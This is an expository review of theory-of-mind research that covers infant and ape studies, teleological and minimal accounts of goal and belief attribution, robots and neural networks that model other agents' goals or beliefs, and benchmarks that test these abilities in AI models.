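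Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, objected that nobody can attribute purposes alone, because inferring what someone wants from their behaviour requires assumptions about what they think. If Sarah had no idea what the man in the cage could see, she could infer nothing from his jumping about whether he wanted the bananas. Bennett therefore rejected both the "restricted" theory of mind and the guess that motivation comes first. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, still held that neither a belief nor a desire can explain behaviour without the other.

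If this is right, mid theory of mind is impossible, because it means attributing goals to a helper without considering what the helper knows. But the mid-level program infers goals using the observer's own information in place of the agent's beliefs, which suggests that the objection can be answered. Bennett is right that an observer needs some picture of the agent's situation, but the observer may use its own picture without attributing it to anyone.

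### Goals without minds

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, think that infants attribute goals without attributing beliefs. They begin by asking why the chicken crossed the road. One answer is "To get to the other side", and another is "It wanted to be on the other side". The first refers only to an outcome that comes after the crossing, while the second refers to a state of the chicken that exists before it.

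An explanation of the first kind is teleological, meaning that it explains an action by what it is for. It relates the action to a goal state and the physical constraints, and it works if the action is the most sensible way to reach that state under those constraints. To make sense of the jumping figure in the 1995 study, infants need to represent only the jump, the goal state and the obstacle. They don't need to think that the figure wants anything or believes that the obstacle is solid.

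This "teleological stance" fails when someone acts on a false belief or pretends, because nothing in the real situation makes the action sensible. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children then extend the stance by adding unreal states of affairs and locating them in the agent. Unreal goal states become desires, and unreal constraints become beliefs. They compare this to introducing imaginary numbers to give negative numbers square roots. On this view, adults don't have to attribute true beliefs when the facts are enough to explain an action, just as they don't have to write 5 as 5 + 0i in ordinary arithmetic.

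Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute desires. They propose testing autistic children, who have difficulty reasoning about beliefs but should still pass the obstacle task if teleological reasoning is a separate system. Passing would show that the system can work without a grasp of belief, but not whether the children were treating the goal as a desire.

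The philosopher Tyler Burge raised a broader version of this doubt in the *Psychological Review* in 2018. He thinks an observer could understand that an agent has a target, that it senses some things and not others, and that inner states drive it towards the target, without treating any of this as mental. Even very simple organisms sense things and pursue targets. Psychologists often assume instead that an observer must either attribute mental states or notice only patterns of behaviour. Burge thinks researchers have read too much into the experiments with infants and animals.

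Some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "mentalistic". *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) compares Gergely and Csibra with Saxe and colleagues, who distinguish connecting an agent to an object from attributing a representation to the agent. Both groups think children go through the same two stages in the same order, but Saxe and colleagues call both stages mentalistic, while Gergely and Csibra reserve the word for the second.

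### What apes understand

Thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's article, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They concluded that chimpanzees understand the goals, intentions, perception and knowledge of others, but found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. They called this a "perception–goal psychology", in contrast to the human "belief–desire psychology".

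Much of the evidence comes from competition over food. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes a 2001 experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee watched a person hide food. The chimpanzee was more likely to go for the food if a dominant rival had not seen it being hidden, or had seen it being hidden but not later moved to a new place. The second result need not show an understanding of false belief, because the chimpanzee only had to expect its rival not to find the food. It did not have to expect the rival to search the old hiding place.

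Apes did badly in tests that required more. In one, a helper saw which of two boxes contained food, then left the room while the boxes were switched, and marked the wrong box on returning. Five-year-olds chose the other box. Apes and four-year-olds did not, although both groups did well when the helper had seen the switch. The apes and four-year-olds seem to have assumed that a well-meaning helper knew where the food was, much as a mid-level observer would.

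Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk doubted even the evidence on perception. According to Andrews's *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, they argued that a chimpanzee could learn from experience that rivals who turn their heads towards food tend to take it. The chimpanzee would then avoid such food without any idea that the rival sees it. They wanted a test in a situation so new that the animal would have no such rule to apply. Andrews replies that prediction may be the wrong thing to test, because people often predict one another's behaviour without thinking about mental states. Someone going to dinner with a pious family, for example, can expect a prayer before the meal just from knowing that the family is pious. Andrews would instead look for signs that chimpanzees try to explain behaviour that puzzles them.

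Later experiments suggested that apes can anticipate the actions of someone with a false belief. In 2016, Krupenye and colleagues, including Call and Tomasello, showed apes films in which a person in an ape costume hid something while an actor watched, then took it away after the actor had left. When the actor came back, the apes tended to look first at the place where the actor had last seen the object. A simple rule about where people search could still explain this. In 2019, Kano and colleagues therefore gave apes experience with screens that looked the same from a distance. Some apes learned that they could see through the screen up close, and others learned that it was opaque. The apes then watched an actor stand behind such a screen while an object moved. Only the apes that had learned the screen was opaque looked to where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be.

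This experiment comes close to the test Povinelli and Vonk asked for, because the apes had to use their own experience to work out what the actor could see. It is better evidence that an animal without language can anticipate mistaken actions than any single experiment with infants. But these experiments measure where apes look first, and many of the false-belief studies with toddlers that later failed to replicate also measured first looks.

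This evidence doesn't show that apes attribute second-order goals. Krupenye and Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos can tell a helper from a hinderer. Unlike the infants in the early hill experiment, the bonobos tended to prefer the hinderer. They could tell the two apart by tracking only whether a goal is completed, so the finding doesn't place them at the mid level.

### Knowledge as the more basic state

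*Knowledge before belief*, a 2021 article by Phillips and colleagues, uses the ape evidence to argue that attributing knowledge is a simpler ability than attributing belief. This is partly because nobody can know something false, so an observer attributing knowledge never has to keep track of a view that conflicts with the facts. Philosophers have often treated knowledge as belief with something added, which suggests the opposite order, with an observer having to understand belief first.

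Some researchers cite a study of rhesus macaques by Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019) as evidence that attributing knowledge differs from attributing a true belief. The monkeys expected a person to reach for a piece of fruit where she had seen it go. If the fruit left its hiding place and came back while she couldn't see, the monkeys no longer had a clear expectation about where she would reach. Her belief was still true, but the monkeys apparently didn't treat her as knowing where the fruit was.

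On this view, an observer can also recognise that somebody else knows more than it does. A visitor who has never seen Maria before might notice that Paul has been watching her all morning. When Paul opens the archive door for her, the visitor can conclude that she is probably going to the archive. A mid-level observer can't learn this from Paul, because it assumes that he knows only what it knows itself. Assuming that others share one's own knowledge is therefore different from attributing knowledge to them, and Phillips and colleagues would count only attribution as an understanding of knowledge.

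### Views in between

In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, Zawidzki (2013) calls the choice between fully understanding mental states and merely generalising about behaviour a "false alternative". Two theories describe what might lie between them.

In *A Theory of Agency*, Leslie proposes that infants interpret agents with three mechanisms arranged in a hierarchy, each supplying information to the next. The first deals with mechanical properties, such as an agent's ability to move without a push. The second deals with actions, including how agents pursue goals, react to what they perceive, and interact with one another. The third deals with attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a flower is behind the left door. The roboticist Brian Scassellati later used the second and third mechanisms in designing a robot.

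Leslie groups goals with perception, as Call and Tomasello do. An infant with only the two lower mechanisms could notice that an elephant was trying to do something for the lion, and perhaps also that the elephant had not seen the lion choose. If so, the door-lifting experiment doesn't show that infants understand anything beyond the level of actions.

Butterfill and Apperly ask what somebody could represent in order to keep track of beliefs without having the concept of belief. They compare this to avoiding poison by smell. A person who throws out foul-smelling food avoids many toxins without knowing what a toxin is. Their "minimal theory of mind" consists of four principles:

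1. Bodily movements form units that are directed to goals. A goal is the function of the movements, which in the simplest case means that movements of this type have produced that outcome before and happen now partly for that reason.
2. An agent can act on an object only if it has encountered it, meaning roughly that the object has been close enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier.
3. An agent "registers" an object in the place where it last encountered it, and needs a correct registration to succeed.
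4. An agent acts as if the object were where it registers it, even if it has moved.

The fourth principle gives the right answer in the Sally and Anne test. Sally registers the marble in the basket, so the observer predicts that she will go to the basket. To make this prediction, the observer only relates Sally to a marble and a place, without attributing to her a representation that could be true or false.

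This shortcut fails when someone is mistaken about identity. Suppose the woman Paul met in the lift is his new manager, but he doesn't know it. He has just seen her in the canteen, so he registers his manager there, even though he knows her only as the woman from the lift. An observer who relied on registration would expect him to look for his manager in the canteen, and would be baffled when he went upstairs to her office. An observer who understood beliefs would see that Paul has mistaken one person for two. Butterfill and Apperly therefore predict that an infant with only a minimal theory of mind can cope with mistakes about location but not about identity.

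Scott, Richman and Baillargeon tested this prediction in 2015 with 17-month-olds. The infants watched a thief steal a rattling toy while its owner was away and leave a silent toy in its place. They seemed to understand that the trick could work only if the silent toy looked the same as the stolen one and the owner did not usually shake her toy when she came back. An infant who relied on registration alone would have no reason to care what the silent toy looked like, because the owner would encounter and register it on her return regardless.

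This is evidence against the strictest version of the minimal account, but Butterfill and Apperly have a possible reply, because they allow that an agent might also register an object's properties. Infants might think that the owner registers a toy of the rattling kind on her tray. Butterfill and Apperly had already used a similar point against an earlier experiment by Scott and Baillargeon with two toy penguins, in which infants could have succeeded by thinking about which *kind* of penguin was where, without considering the identity of either. The test that Butterfill and Apperly propose avoids this problem by using a puppet that looks like one person from one side and another person from the other.

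Adults may have both a minimal and a full-blown theory of mind. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, argue that people have more than one system for reading minds, which would explain why their reasoning about beliefs is only sometimes automatic. If they are right, which theory of mind a test detects would depend on how quickly the person has to respond.

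### A goal inside another goal

These theories mostly concern an agent with a goal about the world. Mid theory of mind also requires a goal about someone else's goal, which looks harder to describe without referring to mental states.

A teleological observer can interpret a single act of helping without placing one goal inside another. When an elephant lifts the flower door, the observer can treat "the lion has the flower" as the goal state and the closed door as the constraint. The lion is part of the outcome, just as Maria's box is part of the outcome when she carries it to the archive.

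If the lion changes its mind, an observer who thinks the elephant's goal is for the lion to have the flower will expect the elephant to lift the wrong door. To predict better, the observer needs to attribute a goal to the elephant such as "the lion gets whatever it is after". Teleology can describe this goal too, if what the lion is after means only the outcome its movements are directed toward. Similarly, a gardener who moves a stake to whichever side a vine is growing has a goal that depends on the direction of the vine's growth, but neither the gardener nor an observer has to think that the vine wants anything.

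Hindering is harder to describe in this way. Csibra and Gergely's explanations refer to present reality and a future state of reality, and anything unreal belongs to the later, mentalistic stage. If a hinderer keeps pushing a climber down the hill, the climber's goal of reaching the top never becomes real. Butterfill and Apperly's version is better suited to this case, because something can have a function that it fails to fulfil, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood.

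The principle that agents take the most sensible route to a goal also doesn't explain preferences, because it doesn't predict which of two goals an agent will choose. Once the doors are in place, the lion's movements aren't aimed at either toy in particular, so the infant has to remember which toy the lion chose before. The even split in the one-toy version also suggests that infants considered what else the lion could have taken.

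A teleological account of the experiment would therefore have to add a ranking of outcomes that belongs to one agent, lasts between its actions and influences later ones. Most people would call that a preference, and denying that a preference is a mental state seems strained. Burge could still say that the ranking is an inner state but not a mental one, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would prove him wrong.

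The teleological observer also uses its own view of the situation, so it treats an elephant that was offstage as if it had seen everything. With nested goals and rankings added, it would reach the same verdicts as the mid-level program. So the mid level's verdicts, including its mistakes, don't require the observer to represent anyone's mind. The even split among infants whose elephants had been offstage is also evidence against a purely teleological account of ten-month-olds, though that result has its weaknesses. Torabian and Grossman go further and interpret the experiment as showing theory of mind in the first year of life. But a version of the second minimal principle might explain it as well. Infants would only have to assume that nobody can serve a goal without having encountered the actions that reveal it.

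### What depends on the answer

The table shows how the main views would classify an observer who copes with each kind of helper. Except where a view mentions goals, knowledge or false beliefs directly, the classifications are inferences from its principles.

| View | Helper who knows the other's goal (mid level) | Helper who doesn't know it (full level, as tested in 2013) | Helper who is mistaken about it (full level, not yet tested) |
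|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing purpose is enough | Theory of mind restricted to purpose | More complete theory of mind | More complete theory of mind |
| Only false belief is good evidence | Not shown | Not shown | Theory of mind |
| Teleological stance | No mental states needed | Beyond the stance | Beyond the stance |
| Three levels of agency | Level of actions | Level of actions, if ignorance just means not having seen | Level of thoughts |
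| Minimal theory of mind | Not yet theory of mind | Not yet theory of mind | Minimal theory of mind, with an added principle for goals |
| Knowledge before belief | Knowledge taken for granted, not attributed | Theory of mind in its more basic form | A later form |

Several of these views put an important boundary between ignorance and false belief, the last two columns. The boundary between the mid and full levels, as Hamlin and colleagues tested them, is one column earlier. Premack and Woodruff's distinction between wanting and knowing supports this earlier boundary, as does the argument of Phillips and colleagues. But an observer could reach the full level in those tests and still have no theory of mind by Dennett's standard.

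Whether Butterfill and Apperly's minimal account counts as theory of mind depends on the definition used, and no experiment can decide between the definitions. They note that if theory of mind requires representing representations, nothing in their construction qualifies. If it requires only attributing states that link what an agent encounters to what it does, and that behave somewhat like mental states, their fourth principle qualifies but the earlier ones don't.

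Experiments can show what an observer is able to do, and Csibra and Gergely identify one practical difference between a teleological observer and one who attributes mental states. A teleological observer can change what someone does only by changing the physical situation, such as by putting something in the way. An observer who attributes mental states can also inform, promise or plead. Suppose Paul has just stepped out of the lift and is reaching for the storeroom door. A teleological observer could block the door, while an observer who realised that Paul didn't know where Maria was going could also tell him.

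In O'Neill's study, two-year-olds gave their parents more information when the parents had missed something. Townrow and Krupenye reported in 2025 that bonobos point to hidden food more often when their human partner hasn't seen where it is. These results suggest that children and bonobos are sensitive to a partner's ignorance, but in both studies the partner needed to know where something was. Neither study tested whether a child or an ape would tell a helper what somebody else wants.

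## Robots and learning systems that attribute goals or beliefs

To tell people useful things, a robot must keep track of what they have missed, and roboticists have been building robots that do this since the 2000s. Very few of these robots watch one agent help another, which is the situation that the mid and full levels of theory of mind describe.

In 2002, Brian Scassellati published a plan for giving a humanoid robot a theory of mind, based on two accounts of how children acquire one. The first was Leslie's hierarchy of mechanisms. In the second, the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed that infants first detect goals and the direction of other people's eyes, then learn to share attention, and later understand beliefs. Scassellati's robot could find faces and eyes and distinguish animate from inanimate things, but it could not yet attribute beliefs. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*,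 Malte Jung writes that roboticists generally regard this work as the first systematic attempt to bring developmental models of theory of mind into their field.

Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, compared what theory of mind did for seven designs. They credited six with handling false beliefs, four with learning about people differently from objects, two with acting ahead of events, and none with actively looking for missing information. Six is a generous count because it includes HAMMER, which the same review describes as limited to understanding intentions. HAMMER recognises an action by checking which of the robot's own motor programs would produce it.

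None of the four benefits involves recognising that one agent wants another to succeed. The closest case was a robot by Vanderelst and Winfield that simulated the consequences of its possible actions and kept a second robot, standing in for a person, from harm. But that robot was the helper, like Paul in the corridor, whereas an observer at the mid level has to recognise when someone else is helping.

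### A network that learns from its own searches

In 2024, Bianco and colleagues borrowed the terms "full" and "mid" for a simplified version of ToMnet, a neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. As Bianco and colleagues describe it, ToMnet watches artificial agents move around a grid and learns to predict what the agents will do, which objects they will collect, and what they would report about the world if asked. It first learns how agents in general behave, then adjusts to a particular agent after a few observations. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on agents with false beliefs, including in a version of the Sally and Anne story.

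ToMnet could learn about beliefs only from agents that reported their own, and a robot among people would seldom get such reports. Bianco and colleagues tried having a network learn from its own mental states instead. Rabinowitz and colleagues had considered this for ToMnet, but thought the network's own states might be too biased a guide to those of others.

The world is an 11 by 11 grid with walls and four objects that look the same, one of which is the target. An actor searching for the target knows its own position and the layout of the walls, but sees the target only within the 5 by 5 squares around the actor. Until then, the actor keeps a probability for each square that the target is there. These probabilities are its belief, which it updates with Bayes' rule as it looks around and uses to plan its route.

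The observer is a network that receives the map, the positions of all four objects and up to five of the actor's past steps. It has to work out which object the actor is after, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Its first layers form a shared trunk that feeds several output branches, called heads. One version has heads for the target, the actor's next move and the actor's next position, and the other adds a head for the actor's belief. Bianco and colleagues trained both versions on 30 searches per map, using between 5 and 300 maps, and tested them on ten new maps.

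An observer has access to its own probabilities but not to a stranger's, so the training searches represent the observer's own behaviour. Its planner supplies the correct answers for all the heads, including the one for beliefs. Applying the trained network to other actors relies on what Bianco and colleagues call the "like-them" assumption, that other actors' minds work in a similar way to the observer's.

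This approach differs from simulation, the theory that people understand an action by running it through their own motor system. A simulating robot would use its planner to reproduce the other agent's actions, while this robot uses its planner only for training. The approach is closer to the theory that observers simply learn which actions go with which effects. Bianco and Ognibene (2020), in *From Psychological Intention Recognition Theories to Adaptive Theory of Mind for Robots*, had suggested that association, simulation and teleological reasoning might all be precursors of theory of mind.

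### How much it helps to predict beliefs

The table shows how often each version identified the target. Each figure is an average over 18 networks that started from different random weights. Some figures come from the fuller tables Bianco and Ognibene published with the 2022 version of the work.

| Test scenes | Training maps | With beliefs | Without beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 5 | 59.26% | 61.51% |
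| All scenes | 25 | 69.45% | 67.57% |
| All scenes | 300 | 72.43% | 71.59% |
| Target hidden from the actor | 15 | 58.17% | 51.11% |
| Target hidden from the actor | 300 | 61.61% | 63.11% |
| Target visible, one distractor in line with it | 25 | 51.44% | 45.78% |
| Target visible, one distractor in line with it | 120 | 56.67% | 43.83% |

Across all scenes, learning to predict beliefs added at most about two percentage points. The gain was small partly because the actor could often see the target, in which case its belief was simply the target's location. When the target was hidden, the gain reached seven points. The largest gain, almost 13 points, came when another object lay on the actor's route to the target, so the actor seemed to be heading for that object instead.

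With three such distractors on the route and the target still hidden, the network without beliefs was right only 11.56% of the time after training on 25 maps, far worse than guessing. The network with beliefs was right 16.61% of the time. Both versions did much better when the actor had already walked past some of the objects, since it would have stopped if one had been the target. When it had passed all three distractors, accuracy was about 97% to 99%.

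The gains at 25, 15 and 120 maps are the largest of their kind, but the extra task didn't help at every training size. With five maps, it made the network slightly worse overall. With 300 maps and a hidden target, the network without beliefs scored a point and a half higher, and its score was the best that either version achieved in those scenes.

Bianco and colleagues explain the pattern by regularisation, meaning that a second task stops a network from memorising the details of too few examples. A network with plenty of examples needs this less. The explanation fits the overall results well, but it also limits what they show about beliefs. The head that predicts the target doesn't receive the output of the head that predicts beliefs, and the two affect each other only through a shared trunk. Nothing in the design makes the network reason that the actor thinks the target is behind a wall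 and will therefore go there. Some other extra task might also have helped, and because Bianco and colleagues compared only two versions, their results don't show how much of the gain comes from beliefs in particular.

Learning from oneself worked for somewhat different actors. When the actor planned less carefully and took up to four times as long to find the target, accuracy after 25 maps fell by only a few points, and the network with beliefs kept a small lead. After 120 maps, that lead had disappeared for the weakest planners in the 2022 tables. Slow actors were harder to predict because they hardly moved during the few steps the network saw.

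Bianco and colleagues also treat the amount of training as a stand-in for age. They conclude that their results support early theory of mind in infants, and suggest that the results could supplement failed replications of infant false-belief studies. These claims go further than the experiments justify. The experiments show that a learner with moderate experience can benefit from learning about beliefs, which is not evidence that infants do learn about them. If the number of maps did correspond to age, the youngest learners would be those with five maps, and the extra task harmed them.

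### Why neither network is at the mid or full level

One paper introduces full and mid theory of mind, then compares a network that predicts beliefs with one that doesn't. This is not a comparison of the two levels, because there is only one actor. No agent has a goal that depends on another agent's goal, and the only beliefs are about where an object is. The network is like someone watching Maria search a corridor for the archive, with no Paul present. The observer may work out which door she wants and how much she knows about the doors.

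Removing beliefs also had a different effect here than in the 2013 program, where it left an observer that assumed everyone knew the relevant facts. The network without a belief head doesn't assume this. It trains on searches by actors that often don't know where the target is, so it can learn how they move without producing a description of their beliefs. This is probably why it did so well with hidden targets once it had enough examples.

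The 2024 paper also describes the infant study inaccurately. It says the computer model best explained infants' "looking behaviour", but the evidence came from their reaching. It lists the study among those in which infants passed false-belief tasks, although no elephant in the show had a false belief. A robot test based on this description might measure the wrong response and use the wrong kind of scene.

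### Machines with goals about other agents' goals

Other researchers have come much closer to the mid level without using the term. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard planning method in which an agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward over time. The reward in their "Social MDP" combines a physical goal, which depends on the state of the world, such as whether the agent has reached a landmark, and a social goal, which depends on the agent's estimate of another agent's reward, much as in *Help or Hinder*.

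The agents can reason at several depths:

- At level 0, an agent has only physical goals.
- At level 1, an agent has a social goal of its own, but assumes that other agents have only physical goals.
- At level 2, an agent assumes that other agents have social goals too.

A level 1 robot in the corridor could help Maria, but it couldn't recognise that Paul was helping her. A level 2 robot could recognise this and, in principle, help Paul to help Maria, for example by clearing a trolley out of his way. So a level 1 robot can have a second-order goal, such as helping Maria, but only a level 2 robot can attribute such goals to others. Only the ability to attribute them corresponds to mid theory of mind.

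The earlier version of the model covered only helping and hindering. The 2021 version adds competition, coercion and exchange, which require the agent to estimate how the other agent wants to treat it. In an exchange, each agent gives a little weight to the other's goal, and the exchange fails if only one of them is willing. Tejwani and colleagues report that the model's judgments of which interaction was taking place agreed closely with people's. The agents had never trained on examples of the interactions.

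The model does not include a helper who has missed something, because its equations have all agents infer one another's goals from the same history of positions and actions. For example, nobody can step out of the lift too late to see where Maria has been taking her boxes. The altered 2013 program had the same limitation. The notation does allow two agents to reach different estimates, so it seems possible to extend the model to include private information.

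Some newer systems do take into account what each agent has observed. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) describes an agent that predicts a partner's next move from the beliefs and goals it attributes to the partner, chooses its own response, and then considers what each of them would observe as a result. *MindPower* (2025) tests whether agents that run on vision-language models can correct a person's false belief and infer and complete an unstated goal. In both cases the machine uses its estimates to choose its own actions, which it could do well without having any opinion about whether someone deserves thanks.

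### Machines that track beliefs about beliefs

Some systems handle nested beliefs without nested goals. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander programmed the humanoid robot Pepper to watch people move coloured cubes between boxes. The robot tracks their beliefs with dynamic epistemic logic, a way of calculating how events change what different agents believe. It stores a set of possible worlds, marks the actual one, and records which worlds each person considers possible. When somebody moves a cube, the program makes two copies of the set, updating one for the people who saw the move and leaving the other unchanged for those who didn't.

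Earlier robots kept a separate record of what each person had seen, which is enough for the Sally and Anne test but, as those researchers implemented it, not for beliefs about beliefs. The logic has no such limit. Dissing and Bolander showed this with a new task for three people, A, B and C, who all begin in the room with the cube in box 1:

1. A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
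3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2. But A didn't see B move it, and knows that B didn't see the last move, so A thinks that B thinks the cube is in box 1. The robot gave this answer, although Dissing and Bolander had not programmed it for this sequence.

Fifty people who had never worked with the robot also took part in 25 Sally-Anne-type tests. The robot gave the right answer every time, but in most tests somebody had to repeat an action because the cameras had missed it, usually because a cube had moved too fast. The reasoning is therefore reliable for the kinds of action the program covers, as long as the robot sees what happens. The reasoning also assumes that the robot is never wrong.

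The robot can use these beliefs to help. If a person says that she has come for a certain cube, it tells her where the cube is only if she is wrong about its location. If she reaches for a box, it infers that she wants something she believes is inside. Apart from such simple rules, it doesn't reason about what people want, and Dissing and Bolander leave intentions and desires to future work.

The robot is therefore hard to place on a scale that runs from mid to full. It keeps track of who has missed what, the ability that separates the full level from the mid level, but it can't attribute the second-order goals that both levels require. If a programmer added a symbol for preferences, the robot could record that an offstage elephant had not learned which toy the lion likes. It still couldn't work out the preference from the lion's choices, or predict what a helper would do about it. The Social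 MDP has the opposite gap, so machines can evidently gain these two abilities in either order.

A learning system may also learn to handle some nested beliefs without direct training. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained small language models from scratch on written Sally and Anne stories, with questions only about what one character believed. The models learned to answer these almost perfectly. Wang and Wang then tested them on what one character believed about another's belief. Accuracy ranged from about 56% to 79%, depending on the number of characters and interactions in the story. Guessing among the three possible containers would be right a third of the time. With a third layer of belief, accuracy was about 46% to 69%. The largest models, with about a billion parameters, stayed above 80% on both kinds of nested question.

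Wang and Wang see this as generalisation from first-order to higher-order theory of mind, but a simpler strategy could produce part of it. When asked what Oliver thinks Jack believes, a model could ignore Oliver and report what Jack believes. It would be right whenever Oliver was right about Jack's belief, so beating random guesses doesn't rule out this strategy. Stories in which the two answers always differ, like the one with A, B and C, would be a stricter test, but even these involve no goals that depend on other goals.

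Research on legible robots comes nearer to a second-order belief in the 2013 sense, which is a belief about a goal. A legible robot moves so that people can easily tell what it is trying to do. If it were carrying Maria's box, it might turn towards the archive earlier than it needed to. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that this requires estimating what an observer thinks the robot's goal is, and gives the robot the aim of making that belief correct. As at the full level, the observer may be uncertain or wrong. But the goal is the robot's own, and the observer isn't trying to help anyone.

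Researchers in this field, like psychologists, use the word "order" inconsistently. For Dissing and Bolander, a first-order belief is about the physical world. Shainkopf and Mirsky (2026), in *Theory of Mind through Partially Ordered Plans*, count a robot's recognition of human intentions as first-order theory of mind. Their robot would store the different sequences in which a person might carry out a plan's steps, so that it could recognise the goal even from an unusual sequence. Readers therefore can't tell whether a robot is at the mid or full level just from a claim that it has first-order or second-order theory of mind.

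### Whether social robots need to infer mental states

Jung objects to the whole approach. He thinks that robots that depend on theory of mind will reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle, though he doesn't deny that it has been useful in robotics. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, he traces the problem to three assumptions: that hidden mental states give behaviour its meaning, that understanding someone means inferring those states, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to infer them.

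Jung counters these with research on conversation and joint activity, in which people settle what an action means by responding to it. A raised hand in a hallway becomes a greeting when the other person waves back. A robot should therefore use its actions partly to propose interpretations, then watch how the other person responds and repair any misunderstanding. Jung wants engineers to spend less effort on modeling hidden states and more on teaching robots to start, sustain and repair an interaction.

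The third assumption does describe most of the work on the two levels. The infants only watched the puppet show, and Bianco and colleagues' network also only observes. Infants perform better with play partners, which somewhat supports Jung's objection.

Jung's examples of systems that do not attribute mental states are less convincing. One is a system for autonomous cars, by Sadigh and colleagues (2016), that takes account of how human drivers will react to the car. It predicts those reactions by assuming that drivers are trying to maximise a reward, which comes close to attributing a goal. The other is language models, which produce fitting replies by predicting what text is likely to come next. Researchers disagree about whether a model can do this well without representing anything like beliefs or goals.

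No direct reply to Jung appears to have been published, but one could be based on Dissing and Bolander's robot. When a person reaches for the wrong box, the robot can alert her immediately because it has recorded that she did not see the object being moved. A robot that relied only on the course of the interaction might have to wait until she had opened the box and looked puzzled, a delay that could matter in a hospital or a workshop.

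The two approaches can also work together. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), which draws on interviews and design work with people in the AI industry, points to research on "mutual theory of mind", in which a person and a machine each adjust their understanding of the other as they interact. In the corridor, Maria would probably thank Paul whether he knew where she was going or had guessed, so a robot couldn't tell from her response which it was. But the robot could ask Paul which door Maria needs next, instead of relying only on his movements.

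## What current tests of AI models measure at each level

No published benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) grades AI models as having mid or full theory of mind. But several benchmarks test the attributions that make up the two levels. Their questions require a model to attribute a goal, a goal about another agent's goal, a belief about the world, a belief about another agent's goal, or a belief about a belief.

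The table gives an example of each. The first is from *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025). The next three are from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about two people in a simulated home. The last follows the pattern of Hi-ToM, a set of stories from 2023.

| What the model attributes | Example | Right answer | Required for |
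|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | A girl goes to one of two objects, which then swap places. Where will she go next? | To the same object in its new place | Mid and full |
| A goal about a goal | Kevin wants a magazine, and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that has none. If she knows what is in the cabinet, is she helping, hindering or indifferent? | Hindering | Mid and full |
| A belief about the world | John asks where the beer is. Mary says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If she was trying to hinder him, where is she least likely to have thought it was? | On the coffee table | Neither |
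| A belief about another's goal | David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. What did she think he wanted, and was she helping? | She thought he wanted it on the coffee table, and she was helping | Full only |
| A belief about a belief | An object moves while people come and go. Where does one person think another thinks it is? | Where the first person thinks the second last saw it | Neither |

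Most benchmarks test reasoning about beliefs about the world or beliefs about beliefs, because their designers started from the Sally and Anne test. A model could do well on all of them without having either full or mid theory of mind.

### Goals of a single agent

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapts infant experiments so that infants and machines can take the same test. A model watches eight short videos and then picks the more expected of two endings. In the videos, for example, an agent might keep going to the same one of two objects. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), by Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, compared infants with neural networks on these tasks. According to New York University, the networks, unlike the infants, showed no sign of understanding the motives behind the agents' actions.

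Hein and Diepold reported in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* that a newer kind of network matched infants more closely than earlier networks did on some tasks. It chose the expected ending in 82% of the videos about an agent's preference, compared with 26% to 48% for earlier networks and 50% for guessing. But every neural network stayed at about 50% on a task about whether one agent's preference carries over to another, a question that matters for both levels. A program with built-in assumptions about minds scored 99%.

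AGENT, a similar benchmark also from 2021, is described in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) as a large set of program-generated 3D animations based on studies of infants' intuitive psychology. Shi and colleagues point out that both benchmarks focus on the mental states of individuals, so neither tests whether a model can tell if one agent wants another to succeed.

Treger and Ullman's task also has a control, in which a person should follow the object while a suitcase should go back to the same place as before. They trained two versions of a network on these scenes. The version with labels for animate and inanimate actors reached perfect accuracy, and the other reached 80% to 87%, depending on how many examples it had. They also compared people with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on a task about animate and inanimate behaviour, and found that the models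 were limited in predicting what people would do.

No one appears to have published BIB or AGENT scores for the general-purpose models of 2026. The older results come mostly from small, specially trained networks, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Animations of helping and hindering

Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) added eight tasks to this line of work in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*. Two of them draw on Hamlin's experiments, including the one with the doors. In the helping task, two agents watch a third go to an object. A barrier then blocks its way, and one onlooker removes it while the other does nothing. The model should predict that the third agent will approach the helper afterwards. In the hindering task, one onlooker puts a barrier in the way, and the model should predict that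 the third agent will approach the other onlooker.

Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of such videos. Its predictions favored the expected ending in 60.7% of the helping videos and 58.3% of the hindering videos, a little better than guessing. Even a perfect score would not show mid theory of mind, because the goal-completion account predicts the same answers. In addition, the helper has always seen what the third agent wants, so the task has no equivalent of the offstage elephants.

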